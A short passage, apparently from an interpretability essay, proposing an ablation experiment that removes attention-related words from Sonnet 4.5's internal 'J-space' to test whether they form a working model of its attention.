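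An ablation could test that. When told to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting, Sonnet 4.5 had "orange" in its J-space, along with "thinking", "imagine" and "focused". An experimenter could remove the last three words and leave "orange" in place. If those three belong to a working model of attention, Sonnet 4.5 should become worse at holding the fruit in mind, or at dropping it when told to, but should still be able to name it. If they only describe the task, removing them should not affect control. Removing an equal number of unrelated words would show whether any loss was specific to those three. Nobody designed the network to guarantee a positive result.
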